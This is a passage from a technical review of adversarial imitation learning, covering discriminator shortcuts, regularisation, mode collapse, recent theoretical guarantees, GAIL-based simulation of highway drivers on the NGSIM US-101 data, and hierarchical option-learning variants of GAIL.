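A discriminator is trained only to tell the demonstrator's data from the learner's, and the quality of the driving may not be the easiest way to do that. If the demonstrator's images come from a real camera and the learner's from a simulator, the discriminator can identify the source from sensor noise or background texture alone, and better driving then doesn't raise the learner's reward.

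Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the problem grows as the learner improves. At first the learner's clumsiness distinguishes it from the demonstrator. Once the two behave similarly, the remaining differences are mostly irrelevant to the task, and the reward becomes uninformative.

One experiment used simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. The arm had to lift a red block and scored a point for every step on which it succeeded, up to 200. A harder version added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. A strengthened form of GAIL ended each run once the learner seemed to be succeeding, so that success stayed rare in the learner's data and still distinguished the demonstrator from the learner. Its best average score in the first 12 hours of training was about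 165 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them. Cloning, which has no discriminator, scored about the same in both versions.

The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in the 100 demonstrations. In a control experiment, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training runs from positions copied from the demonstrations, so that these positions no longer showed whether a run came from the learner or a demonstration. The learner then did much better. The discriminator also gave 25 demonstrations that it had not trained on a D below 0.5, as if they came from the learner, while D approached 1 on the demonstrations it had seen.

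Their remedy uses frames that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first ten of each run, before the arm has done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, the method reverses its training objective on them, so that it stops relying on whatever clue it was using. This raised the score on the harder task to about 180. Spectral normalisation, a general method for limiting how sharply a network's output changes, still failed when the extra blocks were present. A discriminator must detect the red block's position to recognise lifting, so it can also detect the positions of the others.

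The remedy relies on someone knowing which frames contain no relevant behaviour. A recording that begins in a parked car has some. One that begins in moving traffic may have none, because the gap to the car ahead in the very first frame is already the driver's choice. (Driving records also contain misleading correlations that have nothing to do with the discriminator.)

Processing the recordings can also create shortcuts. Researchers who train humanoid robots on human movement first have to map it onto the robot's body, which can leave the feet sliding or sinking into the ground. According to *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a discriminator can recognise the demonstrations by these flaws, which a robot obeying the simulator's physics may be unable to reproduce. *PDM* trains one policy to track the recorded movements in simulation and a second to perform the task. The discriminator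 then compares the two, which both obey the same physics. Vehicle positions estimated from video could have similar flaws, and the same approach might help, but the learner would then imitate the tracking policy's version of the driver, including any tracking errors.

A learner can imitate badly even when the discriminator can barely tell its behavior from the expert's. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game in which a peg strikes a ball, the learner played badly even though discriminator accuracy stayed at 55–60%, close to the 50% expected at GAIL's flat optimum. Probing the discriminator showed that its output fell steadily as the peg got further from the ball.

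The reward used to train the demonstrator included a term for closeness to the ball, so the discriminator had picked up a real part of the objective. The researchers could confirm this only because they knew the reward. The discriminator may also have been telling the two sources apart simply by the size of their actions. A driver's reward function is unknown, so a similar finding about a driver could be part of the objective or a by-product of pursuing it.

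### An overconfident discriminator

Early in training, the learner behaves so differently from the demonstrator that the discriminator can become almost certain about every example. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a survey, calls this *discriminator saturation*. Suppose a small improvement in steering raises D from 0.001 to 0.01. The reward −log(1 − D) rises from 0.001 to 0.01, a difference that noise can easily hide. If the reward is the log-odds instead, it rises from −6.9 to −4.6, which is much easier to detect, but these negative rewards bring back the incentive to end the run.

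The reward can also be unstable. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports experiments on adversarial motion priors, a variant in which the discriminator receives short stretches of movement. When the researchers froze the policy and kept training the discriminator, the rewards varied widely even though the learner's behaviour was no longer changing.

A common remedy is a *gradient penalty*. Write z(s) for the log-odds that the discriminator assigns to a state. Zhang and colleagues add this term to the discriminator's loss:

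λ ( E_demonstrator ‖∇z(s)‖² + E_learner ‖∇z(s)‖² )

The gradient ∇z measures how quickly the log-odds change as the state changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If moving the car five centimetres changes z from 5 to −5, the penalty is large. A smoother discriminator gives partial credit for getting closer to the demonstrator's position, so the learner can improve gradually. Smoothness may be a drawback near a hazard, because stopping just short of a pedestrian and stopping slightly too late are almost the same state but should receive very different rewards.

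In their ablation study, Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices at random. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of performance among the runs that used it, which is roughly the best result someone could expect from trying 13 random configurations. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties performed slightly worse, about as well as dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting that Orsini and colleagues had not seen anyone use in adversarial imitation.

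On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, learners did very well without regularising the discriminator. Regularisation mattered on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand. An unregularised discriminator worked best when it learned 100 to 300 times more slowly than the policy. Input scaling often affected performance more than the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm did. Researchers who compare two methods without tuning these details can easily attribute a difference in performance to the wrong cause.

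### Losing part of the demonstrator's behaviour

Drivers can act differently in the same situation, and an adversarially trained policy may fail to reproduce this variety, a problem called *mode collapse*. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* defines it as settling on a narrow set of trajectories that reliably fool the discriminator. Another survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), describes it as averaging over different strategies, which produces behaviour that no demonstrator would show. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that learns only one strategy always passes on the same side, while one that averages the two drives into the obstacle.

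When expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, GAIL's objective strongly favours learning only one of these strategies over averaging them and hitting the obstacle. If only the choice of side is counted, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the experts is 0.22 for always passing on the left and 0.69, its maximum, for hitting the obstacle. Averaging is more likely to come from a policy network that can represent only one preferred steering angle at a time.

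Dropping a rare habit is penalised even less. Suppose a driver waits for a larger gap one time in ten. A learner that never waits has a divergence of 0.036, about 5% of the maximum, even though those waits may be the most informative about safety. An ideal discriminator would give waiting a very large reward, since only the demonstrator does it, but a learner that never waits never receives that reward. With the log-odds formula, the penalty for omissions is relatively smaller still. As Orsini and colleagues note, its divergence penalises actions the demonstrator never takes far more heavily than the omission of some that the demonstrator does take.

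The usual remedy gives the policy an extra input that selects a strategy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes InfoGAIL, in which this input is a hidden code c and a second classifier tries to recover c from the resulting states and actions. The policy therefore has to behave in recognisably different ways for different codes. Nobody labels the codes, so they may separate cautious drivers from hasty ones or reflect some less useful difference.

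### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Regularisation may also reduce how much data imitation needs. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K practice runs, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about twice as much data. Ordinary imitation of a demonstrator who acts partly at random can, in the worst case, need four times as much data to halve the error.

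The error in this theorem is the distance from a solution of the regularised contest between policy and reward. Zhou and colleagues state that the rate does not directly apply to the ordinary *imitation gap*, the difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's total true reward. The proof also assumes fixed penalty strengths, a convex set of candidate rewards and a class of value functions rich enough to represent every planning step exactly. Even then, the bound on the number of practice runs grows with the fifth power of their length, so runs twice as long could require 32 times as many. The guarantee is about the learner's behaviour relative to a set of possible rewards, so it doesn't show that the learned reward resembles the demonstrator's.

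Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, do bound the ordinary imitation gap. They also explain why starting from a cloned policy helps so little. Their bound contains one error from the initial policy and another from the initial reward. Cloning reduces the first, but a randomly initialised reward leaves the second as large as before. They therefore use the cloned policy π_BC to initialise both, with the starting reward

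r₁(s, a) = log π_BC(a | s)

To justify this choice, they assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy choice rule. In that case

log π_E(a | s) = r*(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)]

where r* is the true reward, V(s) is the value of the current state and s′ is the next state. The V terms are a form of *potential shaping*. Over a whole run they cancel except at the start, so they do not affect the difference in total reward between two policies. The initial reward can therefore guide imitation without being close to r* itself.

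With this initialisation, the reward error shrinks in proportion to C/(KN), where C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. If the clone reaches a state the demonstrator never visits, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states and actions and runs of equal length. If run lengths differed, reward bias could return, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

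Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. It learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods on all eight tasks and needed far fewer interactions on four. Pretraining only the policy gave little benefit. These results concern the learned behaviour, not the recovered reward. The initial reward is an estimate of log π_E, which favours whatever the demonstrator tends to do and also solves Ho and Ermon's inverse problem. The average over s′ depends on the original vehicle's dynamics, so the shaping argument does not extend to a loaded van.

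*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a guarantee about the reward itself. It applies to the min-max problem over rewards and policies that underlies both maximum causal entropy and GAIL, with rewards restricted to weighted sums of known features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the excess divergence between the demonstrator's and learner's trajectories both shrink in proportion to 1/n. When the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator follows a reward of this form, no method can improve on that rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

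The result depends largely on the restriction on rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that if the candidate rewards are instead scaled log-probabilities of actions, log p(a | s), the adversarial contest is equivalent to behavioural cloning. If the demonstrator's true reward includes something missing from the features, the estimated weights converge to the best available fit, which may not reflect what the demonstrator cares about.

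The theorem also assumes that no two sets of weights produce the same optimal behaviour. If every school has a speed camera and every camera is at a school, the features "speed near children" and "speed near cameras" are always equal, so demonstrations can determine only the sum of their weights.

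## Highway driving: imitating recorded traffic in Los Angeles

Researchers who train models to imitate ordinary commuters have to evaluate them against recordings. The Next-Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data set contains the positions of vehicles on about 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, recorded ten times a second for 45 minutes. The road has five through lanes and a sixth for entering and leaving, and the traffic ranges from free-flowing to fully congested. A car at 50 km/h covers the stretch in 46 seconds, so the data include many drivers but only a short recording of each.

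Between 2017 and 2020, a group at Stanford University trained three successive forms of GAIL on these recordings. The group wanted simulated human drivers for testing autonomous vehicles, so it aimed for realism rather than safety itself. A realistic imitation would still stay on the road and avoid other cars, because the recorded drivers did.

### One learned car among recorded ones

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a policy to drive a single car, using recordings from Los Angeles and from Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Each run starts from a recorded frame, and the policy drives one randomly chosen car for ten seconds. The other cars replay their recorded movements, but a car brakes if it is about to hit the policy's car from behind.

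The policy receives 51 numbers. Eight describe the car and its position in the lane. Forty come from 20 simulated lidar beams, which measure the distance and relative speed of the first vehicle they hit. The last three are flags for a collision, leaving the road and driving backwards. The policy outputs an acceleration and a turn rate. Kuefler and colleagues left out the car's previous action because policies that had it relied on it too heavily and neglected the other inputs. A driver's previous action predicts the next one, a tenth of a second later, very well, but it doesn't explain why the driver took either action.

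They tried feed-forward networks, which use only the current observation, and recurrent ones, whose memory can keep track of a car hidden behind a lorry. They trained each kind by cloning and by GAIL. For comparison they used two hand-written rules, one of which, MOBIL, chooses the lane. The other, the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), sets the acceleration. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give it as

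a = a_max [ 1 − (v / v_des)⁴ − (d_des / d)² ]

Here a_max is the maximum acceleration, v is the speed and v_des is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The gap to the car ahead is d, and d_des is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. With typical settings, a driver doing 20 m/s behind a car at the same speed wants a gap of 22 metres. At that distance the formula gives gentle braking of 0.6 m/s². At 11 metres it gives 9.6 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake. Because the braking grows without limit as the gap shrinks, the rule also works in situations that no recording contains.

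Kuefler and colleagues ran every policy 20 times on each of 1,000 scenes. Cloning predicted positions best for roughly the first two seconds, but its errors then built up, while GAIL's trajectories stayed stable. GAIL also collided and left the road considerably less often than cloning. The recurrent GAIL policy came closest to human drivers in lane changes, collisions and time off the road, but it braked hard (at more than 3 m/s²) less often than they do and kept steering slightly left and right on straight stretches.

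The collision rate is difficult to interpret, because the rule-based driver, whose formula should prevent collisions, collided about as often as the recurrent GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the replayed cars are the cause, since they mostly follow their recorded paths even when the car being tested is in the way. GAIL would presumably collide less often if the surrounding cars reacted to it.

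The rule for ending runs may also have inflated GAIL's results. A run stopped as soon as the learner crashed, left the road or reversed, so the reward −log(1 − D) gave it the same incentive to survive that the Hopper robot had when it stayed upright on a constant reward. Some of the careful driving may therefore come from a stopping rule that engineers chose. Training a driver with a constant discriminator would show how much of it does.

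### When the neighbours are learned too

A traffic simulator needs more than one car driven by a learned policy. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that a policy trained to control a single car deteriorates rapidly as it controls more of the cars in a scene.

The cause is again covariate shift. During training, every neighbouring car followed a recording of a human driver. Once the policy drives the neighbours too, each car is surrounded by others that weave a little and leave slightly unusual gaps. If one drifts towards its lane marking, the car beside it moves away, and the next car has to react to something that no human did in the data. GAIL limits compounding errors by training the policy in the conditions it will face, but this training did not include other copies of the policy.

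Parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL) therefore trains the cars together, with a single policy driving them all. Each car acts on its own observations, and the algorithm updates the policy using their pooled experience. Every update also changes how each car's neighbours behave, which makes learning unstable, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues added ten cars every 200 rounds and moved to 100 only for the final phase. They used a discount factor of 0.95 for the first 1,000 rounds, which gave little weight to hazards more than a few seconds ahead, and 0.99 for the last 200. At ten steps a second, a collision five seconds away counts 8% as much as an immediate one under the first setting and 61% under the second.

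They also replaced the discriminator with a *critic* f, which can give a state-action pair any score instead of a probability. The critic tries to make this difference large, and the policy tries to make it small:

E_E[ f(s, a) ] − E_π[ f(s, a) ]

When f is limited in how sharply it can change, the largest possible difference is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. This distance still gives a useful signal when learner and demonstrator are easy to tell apart. Before using the scores as rewards, the algorithm rescales them to an average of zero and a variance of one. An extra step then adds no reward on average, which removes most of the built-in incentive to survive.

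PS-GAIL assumes that all drivers share one reward function, which depends on the state and the driver's own action but not on other drivers' actions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic isn't like this. Some drivers care more than others about smoothness or distance, and a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.

In 20-second simulations with 100 learned cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than single-agent GAIL, especially towards the end. It also had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road, though the group still saw a lot of room for improvement on all three. PS-GAIL's error still grew with the number of learned cars, but much more gradually than single-agent GAIL's.

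### Penalties written by hand

Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, dealt with the problem by telling the learner what to avoid. Their method, reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL), keeps the critic and subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

- R if the car is in a collision
- R if it is at least 10 centimetres off the road
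- R/2 if it brakes at 3 m/s² or harder

If several penalties apply, only the largest counts. A smooth version starts the off-road penalty half a metre before the edge of the road and the braking penalty at 2 m/s², and raises both steadily to their full values. The collision penalty is still applied either in full or not at all. Starting the other two penalties earlier should make it easier to learn which action led to the problem.

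The final values of R, chosen after trying values up to 5,000, were 2,000 for the abrupt version and 1,000 for the smooth one. PS-GAIL's rewards typically differ from zero by about one, so a penalty of 1,000 for a single step of hard braking would outweigh the rewards from an ordinary run of 200 steps.

Training used the first 15 minutes of the Highway 101 recordings, and testing used the other 30. Policies trained with RAIL collided, left the road and braked hard less often than those trained with PS-GAIL, and the smooth penalties significantly reduced off-road driving and hard braking. In their 2020 overview, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the new rates as "much lower". Both papers plot the before-and-after rates as bars without printing the values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

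RAIL also imitated human drivers better. Its cars stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds. Their lane changes, time gaps and distribution of speeds were also more like those of human drivers, although no penalty was based on any of these.

Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, report collision counts for a GAIL policy without penalties. They simulated 20 cars for five seconds in each of 15 Highway 101 scenes. In one version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), they estimated each car's preferred speed and randomness from its own recorded positions.

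| Driver model | Position error after 5 s (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, fitted to each car | 5.9 | 0 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 | 113 |
| IDM, one fit for all cars | 7.3 | 0 |
| GAIL | 10.4 | 53 |
| Constant acceleration | 12.6 | 119 |
| IDM, default settings | 27.8 | 0 |

With only 20 cars in a scene, the counts presumably include a car again at every step for which it stays in contact.

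Holding a constant speed predicts positions better than GAIL but causes twice as many collisions. The default IDM never crashes, but its cars end up 28 metres from where the real ones were. How closely a model matches recorded positions is therefore a poor guide to its safety. *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (2022) measures imitation and safety separately, basing the imitation metrics on real driving data and the safety metrics on what people already know about the task.

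The individually fitted IDM does well on both counts, but its safety comes from its formula, since the recordings supplied only each driver's preferred speed and randomness. The comparison also favours the IDM because it could adapt to each car and because it only follows the car ahead, so it cannot steer off the road or hit someone while changing lanes.

### Poor optimisation or a missing objective

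The recorded drivers avoided collisions, but the reward learned from their driving did not make the policy do so reliably enough, so engineers added an explicit rule against collisions. Training may not have come close enough to its target, or matching recorded behaviour may leave out something the drivers cared about.

RAIL's theory supports the first explanation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity and a critic that is optimal at every round, training converges to the permitted behaviour closest to the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator never does anything forbidden, this is simply the demonstrator's behaviour, which was already PS-GAIL's target. The penalties then help the learner reach the same target by steering its exploration away from bad states. The more human lane changes and time gaps fit this account, since penalties that conflicted with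 the recordings would more likely have made the driving less human.

In practice, training never reaches the ideal solution, so the objective determines which remaining errors matter most. The adversarial reward ranks errors by how unusual they are, whereas the penalty for a step in a collision is twice that for a step of hard braking. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the relative sizes of the penalties express the designer's preferences.

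The recordings could not have determined that ratio. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning can assign almost arbitrary rewards to trajectories the demonstrators never took, as long as they are lower than the rewards for the demonstrated ones. A record without crashes is consistent with both a driver who considers a crash a catastrophe and one who considers it slightly worse than arriving late.

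The penalty for hard braking fits the theory less well, because the recorded drivers sometimes braked hard. According to the theorem, a policy that obeys the constraint cannot reproduce this behaviour, which may be worth keeping. Half a second of hard braking incurs a penalty of 2.5R, while a collision incurs R for each step of contact. Under these penalties, whether the learner should brake to avoid a crash depends partly on how long the cars would touch, rather than on how badly anyone would be hurt.

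Sharing one policy among all drivers can also cause collisions, for example by averaging a driver who always goes first at a merge with one who always gives way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report a related effect on a simulated oval track with aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating drivers. A single GAIL policy kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards the average. Burn-InfoGAIL, a variant that first infers the style from a short recording of the driver, had the lowest error over 30 seconds.

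Comparing RAIL with PS-GAIL cannot separate these causes, because the penalties change the objective and make training easier at the same time. More informative experiments are possible:

- Train PS-GAIL for longer, with larger networks and no penalties. If collisions fell to the human rate, the recordings had contained enough information to reproduce that behaviour.
- Penalise something harmless that people also never do. If this made the driving equally human, the benefit would come from guiding exploration rather than from knowledge about safety.
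- Put the learner in a scene where it must either brake hard or hit another car. Its choice would show how it ranks the two.

Poor optimisation probably explains much of the excess in collisions, since penalties that barely change the theoretical target improved many other aspects of the driving. But that improvement may not be typical. Bitzer (2025), in *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, used 16 hours of recordings from highway ramps and found that a reinforcement signal lowered collision rates but easily made the model worse in other respects. Even if better optimisation removed every excess collision on Highway 101, that would not show how the policy trades off crashes against delays when driving on another road.

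### What matching cannot guarantee among several drivers

In traffic, the best way for one driver to behave depends on how the others would respond, and no amount of optimisation removes this difficulty. Game theorists call a set of policies a *Nash equilibrium* if no driver can do better by changing only their own policy. The *Nash gap* is the most that any one driver could gain by such a change.

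Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, assume that the demonstrators are in equilibrium and ask whether their imitators will be too. Exact matching of occupancy measures recovers the demonstrators' policies, with a Nash gap of zero, if the demonstrators visit every possible state. If they leave some states unvisited, even a perfect match can have a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible up to a constant factor.

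Suppose drivers never force their way into a short gap because the driver behind would refuse to make room. The recordings would then contain no refusals. An imitator that brakes and lets everyone in would match the data perfectly, but another driver could gain by pushing in every time. Data coverage alone would rule this out only if the recorded drivers entered every state, including the dangerous ones.

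Bergerault and colleagues do obtain a guarantee when each demonstrator's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. The Nash gap is then at most

2nε / (1 − γ)²

for n drivers, where ε measures the average difference between the learned and demonstrated action probabilities. With 100 cars and γ = 0.99, ε has to be below 0.0001 before this improves on the trivial limit of 2/(1 − γ). Merging doesn't satisfy the assumption anyway, since whether to pull out depends on whether the other driver will give way.

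If engineers tune an autonomous vehicle in the kind of simulator the Stanford group had in mind, and the imitated drivers always yield, the vehicle may learn to push into short gaps. It will not encounter a driver who refuses to make room until it is on a real highway.

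## Discovering sub-tasks: adversarial imitation with learned options

The Highway 101 recordings don't mark when a driver decided to change lanes, so a policy that separates deciding from steering has to learn that division from unlabelled movements. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers developed several versions of GAIL that attempt this, mostly on simulated robots.

### One hidden code per drive

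Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, introduced the hidden code already mentioned as a remedy for mode collapse. Their algorithm draws the code c at random at the start of each simulated run, say 1 or 2, and the policy π(a | s, c) receives it until the run ends. GAIL's own objective would let the policy ignore c. Li and colleagues therefore subtract λ₁L from the objective that the policy minimises, where λ₁ is a weight and L depends on Q, the second classifier that tries to recover the code:

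L = E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c)

L is a proxy for the *mutual information* between code and driving, which measures how much one reveals about the other. H(c) is the entropy of the code, 0.69 for two equally likely values. In that case, L is 0 if Q always gives both values equal probability, and 0.69 if Q always gives the correct value a probability of 1.

Each training round runs the policy with random codes and updates D as usual. It then trains Q on these runs, where the codes are known, and improves the policy using both D and Q. After training, Q can assign codes to the human recordings.

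The driving test used TORCS, a racing simulator, with camera images as the main input. People recorded 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each, which showed turns on the inside or outside of the track and overtaking on the left or right. With two codes and no labels, InfoGAIL learned one style per code. On the overtaking data, Q assigned 81.9% of the human state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for K-means, a standard clustering method, and 90.8% for a neural network classifier. On the turns, Q was almost always right.

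With flat GAIL, which has no information term, the car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was past. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the discriminator, which scores one state-action pair at a time. The swing produced pairs that resembled the recordings of overtaking on the left, although no human had driven the whole manoeuvre that way.

*InfoGAIL* also reports that its policy drove an average distance of 1,227 before crashing, compared with 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for the human. But the policies in that comparison had no hidden code, and the improvement came from a Wasserstein critic, reuse of old experience and an added reward for speed. The evidence for the code itself is that the algorithm, given two codes, separated left from right in recordings that contained two clear styles.

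### Codes that change during the drive

A code that stays fixed for a whole run can represent a driver who always overtakes on the left, but not one who follows a lorry, pulls out and then settles into the new lane. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma et al., 2018) therefore uses a new code cₜ at every step.

Mutual information then causes a practical problem, because Q would infer each code from the entire drive, including parts that have not happened yet. The policy needs those codes while it is driving. Sharma and colleagues use *directed information* instead, which depends only on the past. Their version of L is

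L = Σₜ E[ log q(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) ]

Training has two stages. In the first, an *autoencoder* learns codes from the recordings. Its encoder uses the current state and the previous code to pick cₜ, and its decoder predicts the demonstrator's action from the state and cₜ, so a code is useful if it helps predict the action. Sharma and colleagues show that this stage amounts to behavioural cloning with options. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the policy adversarially, with the encoder supplying the codes.

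On Hopper, the autoencoder's policy scored 499, and the final policy, after the second stage, scored 3,662. But flat GAIL scored 3,623, so the gain came from adversarial training rather than the hierarchy. The codes still corresponded to recognisable phases of movement, such as jumping, flying and landing.

In another task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The method correctly divided 500 demonstrations into picking and placing, but this was not enough to teach the arm to grasp. It repeatedly reached the object and failed to pick it up, as did the arm trained with flat GAIL. Both improved when Sharma and colleagues added a cloning loss, after which the hierarchical version scored −9.5 and the flat one −12.1, with standard deviations of nearly 5.

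### Matching options as well as actions

Matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure ρ(s, a) recovers a flat policy in every state the demonstrator visits. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that this isn't enough to recover a hierarchical policy, because different combinations of options can produce exactly the same states and actions.

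Their method, Option-GAIL, uses a high-level policy π_H(o | s, o′), which picks the current option o given the state and the previous option o′, and a low-level policy π_L(a | s, o). It matches a larger occupancy measure:

min over (π_H, π_L): divergence between ρ_π(s, a, o, o′) and ρ_E(s, a, o, o′)

Jing and colleagues prove that each such measure corresponds to exactly one pair of policies. Summing ρ over actions and dividing by the total for (s, o′) gives π_H, and a similar division gives π_L.

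The recordings contain no options, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It labels every recording with the options that the current policy makes most probable. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence without trying them all. For 1,000 steps and four options, it needs about 16,000 comparisons instead of 4¹⁰⁰⁰.
2. It trains a discriminator on the tuples (s, a, o, o′) and improves both levels of the policy against it.

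Under certain conditions, repeating these steps never increases the expected divergence. The labels can still be wrong, because the options attributed to the demonstrator come from the learner's own policy. By the uniqueness theorem, a given set of labels corresponds to only one hierarchical policy, but the theorem doesn't determine which labels the demonstrator would have given.

On AntPush, where a four-legged robot must push a block aside to enter a room, Option-GAIL scored 95 and flat GAIL 55, compared with 117 for the demonstrator. A hierarchical policy that matched only states and actions scored 21, worse than flat GAIL. This result supports including options in the discriminator's input, at least on a task with clearly separate stages. On Hopper, matching the options made almost no difference, with scores of 3,700 for Option-GAIL and 3,697 for the hierarchical policy that matched only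 states and actions.

### Several rewards behind one gate

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, had divided the reward as well as the policy. Each option ω has its own discriminator r_ω(s) and its own policy π_ω(a | s), and a *gate* g(ω | s) decides how much each option counts in a given state:

R(s) = Σ g(ω | s) r_ω(s)  and  π(a | s) = Σ g(ω | s) π_ω(a | s)

After each batch of simulated runs, the algorithm updates the gate and the discriminators together, then the policies. It minimises

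Σ g(ω | s) · (classification error of r_ω) + penalties

The gate shifts towards whichever discriminator makes the smaller error in a state, so each specialises. The penalties spread use across the options and keep their outputs different. After training, 98.7% of the gate's values were within 0.001 of 0 or 1, so in practice it picked a single option.

To test OptionGAN under a change of conditions, Henderson and colleagues trained demonstrators under 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times Earth's gravity, then used the recordings to train a learner under normal gravity. The baseline was GAIL without access to the demonstrators' actions, which OptionGAN's discriminators don't receive either. With four options, OptionGAN scored 3,464 on Hopper, compared with 2,775 for the baseline, and 2,219 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,296.

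The gate largely assigned the 0.75 and 1.25 gravity recordings to different options, although the demonstrators had the same goal and differed in the physics they faced. A similar method might learn separate "rewards" from drivers on dry roads and drivers on ice, even if both groups cared equally about safety. The division can still help the learner drive, as it helped the robots walk.

### A reward that depends on the option

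Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) builds the discriminator so that a reward can be read from it. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, extend this to options with a method called H-AIRL. Its discriminator is

D = exp f(s, a, o, o′) / [ exp f(s, a, o, o′) + π(a, o | s, o′) ]

Here f is the candidate reward, and π(a, o | s, o′) is the probability that the hierarchical policy picks both the option and the action. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the usual AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), and an information term:

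L = Σₜ [ H(oₜ | past) + E log P(oₜ | past, latest action and next state) ]

This favours options that are hard to predict before the agent acts but easy to recognise afterwards. Training alternates between labelling the recordings and improving the policy, as in Option-GAIL. A separate network samples the labels, and both levels of the policy learn together.

H-AIRL scored 3,502 on Hopper, compared with 1,841 without the information term and 2,574 with GAIL in place of AIRL. On a version of AntPush, it scored 114 against the demonstrator's 116, while the other two versions scored about 80. These are averages over three training runs.

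The learned reward is harder to interpret because it takes the option as an input. A high reward for steering left under option 3 is informative only if we know what option 3 means, and a different set of options would have a different reward function.

### How much hierarchy adds to flat GAIL

The comparisons below use four codes or options where the number is reported, but *Directed-Info GAIL* does not report it for every task. *OptionGAN*'s flat baseline is again trained without the demonstrator's actions.

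| Source | Hopper, flat | Hopper, hierarchical | Walker, flat | Walker, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 3,736 | 3,716 | 4,159 | 4,239 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 3,623 | 3,662 | 4,858 | 5,084 |
| Jing and colleagues | 535 | 3,700 | 2,788 | 4,837 |

The hierarchical scores on Hopper are nearly identical, and most of the variation is in the baseline. Jing and colleagues' GAIL scored 535 on Hopper, although Ho and Ermon's had matched the demonstrator with a fifth as many state-action pairs. Differences in training time or tuning probably explain much of that gap. Jing and colleagues' GAIL scores on Walker also varied greatly between runs.

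The rankings of the hierarchical methods also vary between papers. Sharma and colleagues found Directed-Info GAIL about equal to flat GAIL, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it did worse, which they attribute to its separate training stages. Chen and colleagues also write that even their reduced versions beat all the earlier methods. That would put Option-GAIL below 1,841 on Hopper, about half of what Jing and colleagues reported, even though Chen and colleagues used the original code.

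Hopper and Walker are repetitive tasks that a flat policy can already learn, so they are a poor test of hierarchy. AntPush gives stronger evidence because it has distinct stages. A motorway journey is more like AntPush in this respect, but of these five methods only InfoGAIL was tested on driving.

### Two ways to divide one lane change

Suppose a driver in the right-hand lane comes level with a gap on the left and moves into it. The recording has one action per second, and two possible segmentations are:

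| Second | State | Steering | Segmentation A | Segmentation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right lane, no gap | Straight | Keep lane | Right side |
| 2 | Right lane, gap alongside | Left | Change lane | Right side |
| 3 | Near the line, pointing left | Left | Change lane | Right side |
| 4 | Over the line, pointing left | Right | Change lane | Left side |
| 5 | Left lane, nearly straight | Right | Change lane | Left side |
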